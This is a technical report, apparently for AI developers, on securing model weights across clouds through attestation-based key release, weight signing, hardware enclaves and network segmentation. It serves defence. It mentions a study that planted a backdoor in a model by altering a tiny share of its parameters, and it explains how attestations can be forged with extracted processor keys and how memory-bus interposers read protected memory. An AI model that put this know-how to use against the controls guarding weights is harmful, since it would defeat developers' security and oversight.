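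Reproducing a build exactly takes some effort, because a build normally has three steps: compiling the program, putting it into a container image and packaging the image for the trusted execution environment. Each step must give identical output every time, and a date stamp in one file is enough to change the hash. Tools exist for parts of this work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention Bazel for Google's images, and a forum post, *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS*, describes a builder that produces bit-for-bit reproducible AWS machine images. Where a build can't be reproduced exactly, experts can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or the parties can rely on a program that an outside group has built and checked.

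Two matching builds can still share a fault if both parties downloaded the same corrupted compiler. At a security conference in 2016, researchers showed that the build tools for one kind of secure environment were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them. The loader should also contain as little outside code as possible, since each library must be audited.

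### Signing the weights

Because the loader is generic, its measurement doesn't cover the weights it loads. An approved loader will run an altered model if someone has encrypted it with the right key. The developer should therefore sign the weights when training ends, and the loader should check the signature before using them.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing a small part of the weights. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an experiment on other models in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In the one-trillion-parameter example, that would be 200 million parameters, or 200 MB. Ordinary testing would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger, but a signature check fails if even one byte has changed.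 The same article covers guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which advise companies to check a model file's signature before testing the model's behaviour, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. Their advice is about models that anyone can download, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that copies its weights to three clouds.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, published in 2025 by an open-source security group, provides a common format for signatures. It keeps the signature in a separate file, and can tie it to the signer's identity and record it in a public log. Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue, and Google signs its models on Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data. According to the SC Media commentary *Enterprise AI is quietly undoing a decade of credential hygiene*, which gives no figures, few companies require a valid signature before they load a model.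 The commentary also points out that a common file format for models can run code while it loads, so the signature has to be checked before the file is opened.

A signature proves only that the weights haven't changed since someone signed them. If an attacker altered the model during training, the developer will sign the altered version.

### Three clouds, three kinds of evidence

The IETF divides attestation into three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. Here the attester is the machine requesting access to the weights, and the relying party is the service that releases the key. The clouds divide the work differently.

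| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | AWS KMS | Google Cloud Attestation | Azure Attestation |
| Relying party | AWS KMS | Google's identity system, then Cloud KMS | Key Vault |
| Condition for one exact version | Image hash, or the boot measurements PCR4 and PCR12 | Hash of the container image | Hash of the protected program, or of the container's configuration |
| Looser condition | PCR7, which covers the permitted signing certificates | Fingerprint of the image's signing key | Identity of the program's signer |
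| Who can read the reply | The holder of the attested private key | Normally, any program with the resulting credential | The holder of the attested private key |

On AWS, the machine sends its attestation directly to the key service, which checks it against conditions in the key's policy. This originally worked only for enclaves, which are small isolated environments inside a rented machine. AWS extended it to whole machines in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machines with Nvidia GPUs or Trainium chips among the supported types.

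Google and Microsoft use a separate verifier that issues a signed token, which the machine shows to the relying party. The IETF calls this the passport model. *Key Broker Service (KBS)*, documentation from the open-source project Confidential Containers, recommends it where one organisation checks the machines and another hands out the secrets. The developer in the example is in this position, but must then trust the verifier. If Google's verifier issues a false token for one of Google's own machines, a key service that accepts the token will release the key. To avoid this, the developer's service would have to check the hardware's original evidence itself.

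Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* describes a release policy as a list of trusted verifiers, each with conditions on what its tokens must contain. If a token lacks a required item, the condition fails. Key Vault can accept tokens from verifiers outside Microsoft if they meet its technical requirements and use certificates from DigiCert, the only public certificate authority it currently trusts for this.

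Copying a sample key-release rule can be risky. One sample in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* requires genuine AMD hardware and an Azure-compliant confidential machine, but sets no condition on the software. A developer that used it for weights would rely on ordinary account permissions to keep out every other confidential machine in Azure. The heading of another sample describes a check on the program's signer "or" its measurement, while the rule itself requires both. That mistake makes the rule stricter, but the opposite mistake would let in programs that should fail.

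A developer that wants one key service for all three clouds has to translate its rule for releasing keys into each cloud's terms. The rule might be "version 7.2 of the loader, with debugging off, on a supported platform". For AWS, it becomes a set of boot measurements for a machine image. For Google, it becomes the hash of a container, a debug status of `disabled-since-boot` and a support label. For Azure, it becomes a configuration hash and a compliance status. These values look unrelated even if all three images come from the same source code, so each release needs at least three approvals. AWS provides built-in checks only for its own key service, so a developer that sends AWS attestations elsewhere has to write the software that reads and validates them.

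NCC Group (2025) found an example of translation going wrong between Google and AWS. Google can issue tokens that let a program in Confidential Space, its service for running containers in protected machines, take on a role in AWS. If the AWS rule doesn't check for the label STABLE, a program on a debug image may be able to take on the role too. Debug images let operators see inside in a way that production images are meant to prevent. Google documents the label, but NCC Group thought readers might not realise how important it is.

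A rule can also fail because of the label's format. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the AWS version of the token joins all the labels into one string, such as `LATEST=STABLE=USABLE`. A rule that looks for exactly `STABLE` will reject this image even though it is up to date. An engineer might then delete the check to get the service running, creating the hole that NCC Group described. As with token exchange, the developer should test requests that ought to fail, including one from a debug image on each cloud.

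OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing software, announced a common evidence format called TRACE in August 2026. It builds on the IETF's work and is meant to work across clouds. With a shared format, the developer would need to write only one parser instead of three, but somebody would still have to decide which AWS boot measurement corresponds to which Google container. Using a different data key for each cloud's copy of the weights limits the damage if one of these matches is wrong.

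### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for releasing model keys to machines that someone else controls. It comes with a Python software kit and 91 public tests. The specification closely follows the 2025 protocol but adds a policy that both sides sign, a fresh challenge and a requirement to renew permission.

The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the evidence a machine must provide. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. To get the key, a machine first requests a single-use challenge. It then returns an attestation from its processor, and from its GPU if the policy requires one, that covers the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key. The key service checks the signatures, the certificates and their revocation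 status, and whether the evidence is fresh. If everything is valid and matches the manifest, it encrypts the key so that only that machine can read it.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the key service must already have the approved manifest on file. If it accepted whatever manifest the machine sent, an attacker could write one, sign it properly and approve their own software.

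*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OPAQUE's claims that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud, and that two independent builds of the kit matched across 5,948 files. These claims are plausible, but they come from the company that wrote the specification. The reported tests did not include an AWS machine, a Trainium chip or a TPU. An H100 has far too little memory for the 1 TB model, so a test on one is weak evidence of how the exchange would work for a replica spread over ten accelerators.

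The public tests prove less, because they all use made-up evidence and certificates, and none verifies a GPU's signature. They fall into four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests, and cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, what happens while the model runs, and models derived from other models. The quick demonstration runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder for the key. Siddique used it to show that the service releases the key for the approved measurement but not for a changed one. He says that this doesn't demonstrate hardware protection or encrypted delivery of the key, and that passing the 91 tests isn't independent certification.

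The tests show that OPAQUE's code follows its own rules. A developer would still have to run the exchange on the machines it plans to rent and try to break it there. No test of this kind can address the case Pogorelec describes, in which an attacker has extracted a signing key from the hardware, because the attacker's signatures would then be as valid as the machine's own.

### Withdrawing a key

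Refusing the key to a machine that has not started yet fully prevents it from decrypting the weights. A thief who has only the encrypted files is similarly unable to read them. If the developer destroys every copy of the keys, those files should remain unreadable unless someone breaks the cipher.

Withdrawing permission doesn't stop a running replica, because it has already decrypted the weights. Suppose the developer withdraws permission for a version of the loader because it has a flaw. No new replica can start with that version, but the 150 already running continue to answer prompts, and an attacker can still exploit the flaw in them. The developer has to shut them down as well.

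The Weight Custody Manifest makes permission to serve the model expire unless the protected program renews it at set intervals. If the program can't renew it, it must stop serving and wipe its key. With hourly renewal, a replica would run for at most an hour after permission is withdrawn. The program must also erase the full unencrypted copy of the weights held by the accelerators, which they can use without the key. Siddique warns that a status change in the Python software doesn't prove that anything has left memory, and that the program needs a suitable clock. A host that controls the clock could slow it to delay the next renewal.

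Renewal, like the use of short-lived certificates, requires a service that is always available, which seems to conflict with keeping the key service offline. A developer could resolve this by running a separate service that stays online to renew permission but holds no keys. The key service would then connect only when a replica starts.

All of this depends on approved software obeying the rules. A thief who has copied the data key and the encrypted files, or the unencrypted weights from memory, can run the model on their own software without asking for renewal.

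## How far trusted hardware can be relied on

Key release protects the weights only if nobody outside the trusted execution environment can read its memory and only the hardware can sign attestations. In 2025, researchers read this memory and forged attestations on widely used server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacks required physical access to the machines, which some of a cloud provider's staff have but most other potential attackers don't.

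### How a processor keeps the host out

An operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs. A hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, can read the memory of each one. Software alone can't prevent such access, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, because whoever controls the host can load other software that bypasses the protection. In a trusted execution environment, the processor blocks this access.

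The processor blocks the host from reading the protected memory and disables breakpoints, traces and counters that could reveal what the program is doing. It also encrypts whatever the environment writes to the machine's memory chips and decrypts it when it is read back. According to *Encryption & Key Management*, documentation from the Canadian AI company Cohere, the processor generates the encryption key, never exposes it to outside software and destroys it at shutdown.

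Products differ in how much they put inside the boundary. Intel's SGX protects one part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. A developer can move existing inference software into a confidential virtual machine without rewriting it, but a flaw in that machine's operating system also puts the weights at risk.

Attestation depends on a chain of signing keys. On Intel machines, a small program signed by Intel holds a certification key unique to the processor. This key certifies an attestation key, which signs the attestations. A key service elsewhere checks the signatures from the attestation back to Intel's certificates. If they are all valid, the service accepts the attestation as evidence that a genuine processor measured the loader. But it can't observe the machine, so it can't distinguish a genuine attestation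 from one forged with a copy of the processor's certification key.

### Extending the boundary to accelerators

The accelerators lie outside this boundary, at the other end of the PCIe bus. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring them inside.

The stronger approach is to build the protection into the accelerator, which then isolates its own memory, disables its debugging features and signs attestations about its own state. In the strictest version, only the accelerator gets the data key, and the host's programs just forward ciphertext. In the other version, a loader in a confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them to the accelerator. The key service therefore has to check attestations from both the processor and the accelerator.

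A developer can also attach an accelerator without these features to a protected processor. Either the hardware lets only the trusted execution environment use the accelerator, or the environment covers the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator. Data crosses the bus unencrypted in both cases, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't consider the approach fully secure. Someone who tapped the bus while a server was starting could in principle record all 1 TB of weights.

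Neither approach automatically covers the links between accelerators, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of their paper. In the example, ten accelerators share one replica and exchange intermediate results for every token. Those results are computed from customers' prompts, while each accelerator's share of the weights mostly stays on that accelerator. An unprotected link therefore probably puts customers' data at greater risk than the weights.

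### Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips

NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The table shows what each chip family offered by late 2026, and a protection marked "unclear" may still be present.

| Accelerator | Protection of the chip | Protection of links between chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Built in | No NVLink encryption claimed in Nvidia's 2026 description |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Built in | Encrypted NVLink across up to 8 GPUs (HGX B200 and B300) |
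| Nvidia Rubin | Built in | Across a whole rack (Vera Rubin NVL72), according to Nvidia |
| Google TPU | Memory encryption and attestation, according to Google | Unclear |
| Amazon Trainium | AWS can attest the host machine; protection inside the chip is unclear | Unclear |

The Blackwell entry comes from Nvidia's technical account, and the Rubin entry from its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*. The limit of eight GPUs restricts model size. At 100 GB of weights per GPU, eight hold 800 GB, so the 1 TB model doesn't fit. It fits if each GPU can hold 125 GB of weights and still have enough memory for the key-value cache. A model several times larger would need rack-scale protection.

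AWS's attestation of Trainium machines covers only the host's startup software, so it is weak evidence of who can read the Trainium chip's memory. A developer should get written answers from Google and Amazon about who can read their chips' memory before treating those chips as equivalent to Nvidia's. The same question applies to AMD's GPUs. VentureBeat contrasts AMD's emphasis on open standards in its Helios rack with Nvidia's decision to design confidential computing into every component.

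A gap in one cloud's hardware protection can expose some of the prompts but all of the weights. Suppose the 50 replicas in cloud C run on chips with weaker protection. About a third of the prompts pass through them, and the router can send the most sensitive customers' prompts to A or B instead. The weights, however, are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre in use, as Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Using a separate data key for each cloud doesn't help here, since each key decrypts a copy of the same weights.

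The developer can keep its most dangerous model off the weaker chips, which in this example means giving up a third of its capacity, or it can run the model there and rely more heavily on guards and monitoring. The first choice seems right for a model that could help someone build a weapon. For an older model whose weights are worth less, the extra capacity may well justify the risk.

### The cost in speed

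The arithmetic inside a GPU runs as fast with protection as without. The delays come from encrypting data on its way in and out, and from starting each piece of work securely. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* calls the overall effect modest but gives no figures.

In 2026 Nvidia claimed that a protected server reached up to 98% of its unprotected performance. It tested Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, at 8-bit precision on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX. The server handled 4 to 256 requests at a time, with prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the loss in tokens per second for some of these settings.

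| Simultaneous requests | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Across all 14 settings, the loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9%. The 98% figure therefore describes a favourable case, and 96% would be closer to typical. The loss was usually larger for shorter prompts, probably because the overhead of each secure launch is then spread over less work.

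The test leaves out some things a developer would want to know. Nvidia says it measured the time to the first token, but the published table omits it. The figures also describe steady operation, so they don't show how much longer a replica takes to load its weights over an encrypted connection. Nvidia had to change two pieces of inference software to get these results, and a developer with its own software may have to do similar work. One memory option was off in the unprotected runs, so they may not show the top speed without protection.

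Nvidia took these measurements on its own product. A developer can check them by running its own traffic on one machine with protection on and then off. If the average loss matches Nvidia's, a service with 150 replicas needs about 6 more to handle the same traffic, or about 12 at the worst loss in the test. The extra replicas are expensive, but that is hardly a reason to leave leading models unprotected.

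### Attacks on the memory bus

All three attacks of 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacker has to open the server to install it. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

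The attacks exploit a compromise in how servers encrypt memory. SGX on personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but it covered at most 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to a method that produces the same ciphertext whenever a program writes the same data to the same memory address. An observer can't read the data directly, but can see when a value repeats. By matching repeated ciphertext to values they could predict, the researchers worked out secret keys. The server method also doesn't reliably detect that someone has altered memory or restored an older version.

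| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| What the researchers obtained | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory | An SGX attestation key | An Intel certification key valid for SGX and TDX; signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |
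| Intel's position | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

SecurityWeek reported that researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which also works against AMD's SEV-SNP. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and later extended it into TEE.fail. For TEE.fail, they also had to modify the host's operating system. That adds little difficulty for a provider's staff, since trusted execution environments are designed to protect against a hostile operating system.

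Intel responded to the two earlier attacks by citing a 2021 publication that had already placed such attacks out of scope, and it planned no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors offers some protection against Battering RAM, but Intel doesn't claim that it stops the other two attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that AMD plans no mitigation. Nvidia acknowledged the report and was preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, a brief secondary account.

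The chipmakers correctly say that they never promised to stop these attacks. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical access. But cloud companies sell the technology as protection from the cloud provider, which owns the building and employs the technicians. RAND's SL4 and SL5 require trusted execution environments with protection against physical attacks. A developer can't meet that requirement with these processors alone, so it has to add locked cages, guards and checks on maintenance work.

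Firmware updates are unlikely to stop physical attacks on memory encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. When firmware can fix a physical flaw, a vendor may do so even if the flaw is outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such flaw, which AMD fixed in December 2025.

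Fabricked, an attack that needs no interposer, could let a malicious cloud host read the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestations. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers at ETH Zurich reported it to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published guidance, with patches for three generations of processors, in April 2026. During those eight months, checking attestations carefully would not have warned a customer of the attack.

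A host can also learn something from a program's pattern of memory use, even if it can't read the contents. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that traces these patterns in Intel's confidential virtual machines. AMD says the techniques are already known and outside the scope of its own protection, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret values. A related 2024 attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights by observing ciphertext, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

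In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked priorities for AI security, placing confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells AI security services. Still, the module would be much less necessary if existing chips already resisted physical attack.

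### One signing key is enough

Suppose a thief has stolen the encrypted weights from cloud C but has no physical access to its machines. The thief buys a server with an up-to-date Intel processor and extracts its certification key at home. They write a false attestation containing their own public key and the approved loader's measurement, which normally isn't secret. They sign it with an attestation key certified with the extracted key.

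The developer's key service finds a valid chain of signatures and the right measurement, so it encrypts the data key with the thief's public key and sends it back. The thief can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer with no protected memory. The fresh challenge in the Weight Custody Manifest doesn't prevent this, because the thief can sign the challenge too.

If the key service accepts every genuine Intel processor, its security depends on the worst-guarded one in the world. A thief's server can keep passing attestation with a stolen attestation key because Intel can't revoke the key until it learns of the theft. The only sign in the developer's log may be one more key release than the number of replicas the developer ordered.

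Requiring a GPU attestation as well may not help. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's checks while running two applications, including a language-model interface, without any hardware protection.

The best available defence is to accept only particular processors. Intel advises those who rely on attestation to find out how well a machine's owner guards it, and says owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. In the example, cloud C would give the developer the identities of the processors that host its 50 replicas, and the key service would refuse all others, including the thief's home server. The provider would have to update the list whenever it replaced a machine, and the developer would have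 to trust the list.

A list still doesn't stop a technician who has access to one of the listed machines. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key from a protected program's memory without forging an attestation. The same attack might work on a loader's 32-byte data key. Nobody can safely insert an interposer into a running server, so the developer should ask the provider to report every shutdown of its hosts, and should require an inspection before a host that was shut down receives a key again.

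### Limits on the provider's staff

A provider can reduce what its own staff can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that it install no control programs inside customers' virtual machines and let customers manage everything inside them. It can also restrict its staff's access to the control plane.

AWS built its Nitro System to keep its own operators out, and commits to this in its service terms. Outsiders find such claims hard to check, so NCC Group's review is stronger evidence than Amazon's word alone. But the review dates from 2023, and a developer can't use it to confirm whether a particular server is in the same state today.

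Attestation can partly fill this gap. A developer that uses an Intel or AMD processor in another company's data centre can rely on the chipmaker as a check on the provider. On Nitro, Amazon makes the hardware, signs the evidence and employs the technicians. This makes Nitro a poor choice for a developer whose main worry is Amazon, though it doesn't make it weaker against an outsider. TEE.fail doesn't report testing Nitro.

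Restricting staff access and encrypting memory also leave some ordinary risks in place. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* warns that protected containers don't prevent flaws in the application, and that an operator can still stop a workload or refuse to run it. If an attacker's prompt exploits a flaw in the inference server to run code, the processor protects that code from the host just as it protects the server's own code.

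### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

On 16 September 2026 Cohere added an encrypted version to Model Vault, its service for running models on machines reserved for a single customer. Customers can run Cohere's models or open ones such as Gemma and GPT-OSS. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* lists the United States as the only region so far. Reserving machines this way gives up the savings from batching different customers' prompts.

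The proxy, a small program on the customer's side, requests evidence from the confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPU. It compares the measurements in that evidence with the approved ones, then encrypts the prompt with a public key whose matching private key exists only inside protected machines. This spares customers from validating attestations themselves, which 84% of respondents had trouble with in a survey reported by VentureBeat.

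Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, found it unclear whether verification happens once at startup or on every request. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the proxy verifies the vault before each session and that every response comes with a certificate the customer's program can check. On AMD machines, the proxy evaluates the processor's evidence itself and relies on Nvidia's service for the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel evaluates the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes.

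A successful check identifies the build that received the prompt, but only the source code can show whether that build logs or leaks prompts. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the software inside the vault as open source, but Kerner reports that at launch Cohere was still planning to publish the full serving stack. Some firmware from the chipmaker and the cloud provider remains closed. Until outsiders can rebuild the rest from source, customers can detect a changed build but still have to trust Cohere about what the approved build does.

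Cohere rightly lists side channels and "deep physical access" among the remaining risks, but its examples of physical attacks, such as probing inside a chip, make them sound harder than they are. TEE.fail recovered keys from encrypted memory with hobbyist equipment, which contradicts the claim in Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* that memory dumps reveal nothing useful because data outside the processor is always ciphertext.

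A protected machine shares its private key with any other machine that passes attestation, so that every replica can decrypt a customer's requests. Unless Cohere also checks which physical machine is requesting the key, an attacker who has extracted one signing key might use it to forge an attestation and obtain the key to that customer's whole vault. Intel offers a way to verify its attestation service, but the proof consists of SGX attestations, which WireTap showed how to forge.

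Cohere's offer also mainly protects prompts and answers. In its security model, Cohere promises to hide them from the cloud provider, the model's supplier and itself, but it makes no comparable promise to suppliers about their weights. A reference design from Nvidia is more useful to a developer that wants to protect weights on someone else's machines, because the developer delivers the model encrypted and keeps control of it on the customer's premises. However, a system would have to be built from that design, and Cohere's service is already available.

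### CoreWeave's framework

CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI, announced its six-layer Zero Trust AI Framework on 21 October 2026. Customers can keep the keys to their stored data in their own systems and must approve support staff's access to their machines. They can also demand an attestation before releasing a secret. CoreWeave encrypts traffic across its backbone network. The fifth layer, a promise not to train CoreWeave's own models on customers' data, is a policy, although the company says the framework replaces assurances with architecture.

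The remaining layer, protection of data in use, is the one that matters most for unencrypted weights, but CoreWeave says only that it "intends" to provide it. It plans to start with selected machines, including Nvidia's HGX Rubin NVL8, which it expects to offer in the fourth quarter of 2026. An earlier CoreWeave page said a wider hardware attestation system was still in development, and the October announcement contains no test results or technical specification.

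If CoreWeave became a fourth cloud in the example, the developer could already keep the key to its stored weights outside CoreWeave. But once a replica had loaded the weights, whoever controlled the host might be able to read them. Before sending its best model, the developer should ask for a test on the Rubin machines themselves, with evidence from the processor and every GPU. The test should include a forged attestation to see whether the developer's key service refuses it.

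## Segmenting the serving network, down to the accelerators

Memory encryption limits what a host can read, but an inference server must still accept connections from other programs. An attacker who takes over one of those programs can use its connection to attack the server. Segmentation reduces this risk by letting each part of the service contact only the parts it needs. The usual enterprise methods work well for the gateway, the router and the key service, but much less well inside a replica, where ten accelerators behave almost like one machine.

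### Rules by address and rules by identity

A segmentation rule can identify programs by network address or by workload identity. Suppose the router in cloud A sends prompts to inference servers in cloud C. The traffic leaves A through an egress proxy and enters C through an ingress proxy, with a firewall at the edge of each cloud. With invented addresses, the two kinds of rule for this connection might be:

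| | Address rule | Identity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | `10.1.0.5`, A's egress proxy | `spiffe://cloud-a.example/router` |
| Receiver | `10.3.0.5`, C's ingress proxy, port 15443 | `spiffe://cloud-c.example/inference` |
| What the caller may do | Send anything to that port | Submit a prompt |
| Enforcement point | The firewalls | The proxies beside the two programs |
| Reason to change it | A proxy moves | A program's job changes |

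Address rules alone are hard to maintain when programs move. With one router in each of three clouds and 150 inference servers in total, there are 450 pairs of addresses. If every server restarts once a day at a new address, the rules need 450 edits a day. The developer could instead give each cloud's inference servers a fixed range of addresses, which takes only nine rules. But those rules would also admit traffic to any other program in the range, such as a forgotten test tool.

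Chandramouli and Butcher nevertheless advise against relying on identity rules alone. Some regulations and industry standards, such as the one for payment cards, still require network controls. A request's location also helps in judging its risk, and identities can be hard to keep consistent across clouds that name programs differently. They recommend fairly static address rules between gateways, with more detailed identity rules on top. If someone overlooks an open network path, the identity rules can still block unauthorised traffic on it.

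Address rules can also protect C when the identity system fails. An attacker who steals A's signing key can impersonate the router, but C's firewall will still block any connection that doesn't come from A's egress proxy, so the attacker must also break into A's network.

Chandramouli and Butcher would relax the address rules in exchange for stricter identity rules. That makes sense for a large company with hundreds of applications, but a model service has so few legitimate connections that the developer can probably keep both strict. Messenger and Kularathna describe a similar combination on Google's Kubernetes service, with workload identities and a network perimeter meant to keep data from leaving.

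A middle option is to have the container system's own network software enforce rules that identify programs by name. These rules are easier to maintain than lists of addresses, but the software usually can't distinguish a request to generate text from a request to load different weights, because it doesn't examine individual requests.

### A rule table for the example

The table below applies both kinds of rule to the developer's service, assuming that each cloud has its own gateway, router, inference servers and weight store, and that the developer keeps the key service and the combined log outside all three clouds. Each entry shows who may open a connection. Replies use the same connection, so they need no separate rule.

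| From | Router | Inference server | Weight store | Key service | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Same cloud | No | No | No | Add entries |
| Router | No | Any cloud, prompts only | No | No | Add entries |
| Inference server | No | Same replica only | Same cloud, read only | Yes, with attestation | Add entries |
| Weight store | No | No | No | No | Add entries |
| Key service | No | No | No | No | Add entries |
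| Log | No | No | No | No | No |

The gateway has no column in the table because only customers connect to it. The table allows nine of the 30 possible connections among the six components, counting each direction separately. An attacker who takes over the gateway can read the prompts that pass through it but has no direct route to the weights.

The inference server is the most dangerous component for an attacker to control. It's the only one that can contact both the weight store and the key service, and it already holds the unencrypted weights. Under the rules in the table, it has no route to the internet, so an attacker would have to send data out through the router or hide it in log entries.

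A few exceptions are necessary. The publishing program needs access to all three weight stores, preferably only while a release is in progress. The key service may have to download lists of revoked certificates from chipmakers, and engineers sometimes need access to investigate a fault. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date, or the table will soon stop matching the network.

### What mutual authentication costs

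Identity rules depend on the certificate exchange at the start of each connection, usually using the mutual TLS protocol. Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, measured the delay in a Kubernetes cluster on Google's cloud. One program sent requests to a simple web server, which waited 200 milliseconds before each reply to imitate real work.

Without a mesh or encryption, 99% of requests finished within 0.22 seconds. Adding mutual TLS directly to the two programs raised this time by at most 3%, but processor and memory use rose by up to 100%. Service meshes added much more delay. The table gives the results at 3,200 requests per second over 1,600 connections, and the last column is for programs on different machines.

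| Service mesh | Where its proxies run | Increase in the 99% figure | Extra processor cores, both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istio Ambient | One per machine | 8% | 0.47 |
| Linkerd | One beside each program | 33% | 0.37 |
| Cilium | One per machine | 99% | 0.13 |
| Istio | One beside each program | 166% | 1.48 |

Adding Istio cut the number of requests the system could handle by 95%. Turning off mutual TLS made little difference, so most of the delay didn't come from authentication. Throughput rose almost fivefold when the proxy also stopped parsing each web request. But a proxy has to read requests to enforce a rule such as "prompts only", so a developer that wants this rule has to accept at least part of the slowdown. Cilium's result also needs a caveat, because by design Cilium doesn't encrypt traffic between programs on the same machine.

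These delays are tolerable for prompts and answers. If each of the 150 replicas handles 100 requests at a time and an answer takes ten seconds, the service receives 1,500 requests per second, less than half the rate in the test. Even Istio's increase is under 0.4 seconds, or about 4% of a ten-second answer. A request crosses two connections, from gateway to router and from router to inference server, so the total increase might be twice that. The test did not include connections between clusters, so a developer should measure the delay between its own clouds.

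Anything like this would be too slow between accelerators that share a replica. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the accelerators exchange results after each one. A proxy that added just one millisecond to each exchange would add a tenth of a second to every token, and 50 seconds to a 500-token answer.

### Traffic the proxies never see

Accelerators exchange data over links that bypass the proxies. On an ordinary network, data passes through the operating system, which can apply firewall rules or redirect the traffic to a proxy. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a network card reads or writes memory on another machine without using the operating system's network software. In GPU clusters, the card can move data directly to and from accelerator memory.

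*The Life of a Token* (2026) describes the main links. Inside a server, data travels over PCIe and, between Nvidia GPUs, over NVLink. Between servers, clusters often use InfiniBand, a network built for RDMA, or RoCE, which carries RDMA over Ethernet. If each server holds eight accelerators, the ten that share a replica need two servers, so their traffic travels both within and between servers.

RoCE wraps its data in ordinary internet packets, so network equipment can inspect and filter them by address, but software on the server can't. The rules that Kubernetes applies to containers work on ordinary internet traffic, and *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't take RDMA into account. An engineer could test every entry in the rule table, find that each forbidden connection fails, and still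 have an open path between two replicas over RDMA.

RDMA also has no built-in encryption or authentication of the kind the mesh provides, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026). At 200 gigabits per second, the top speed of the network that Watson and colleagues tested, these links can transfer the 1 TB model in 40 seconds. The same transfer takes more than 13 minutes at the 10 gigabits per second assumed earlier for a thief's outside connection.

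### Serving software that trusts its own network

The programs that coordinate a replica's servers often trust every message they receive. According to the *Security* page of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, all communication between machines in a multi-machine deployment is insecure by default, and operators must put the machines on an isolated network. The insecure communication includes the exchange of intermediate results and the transfer of the key-value cache.

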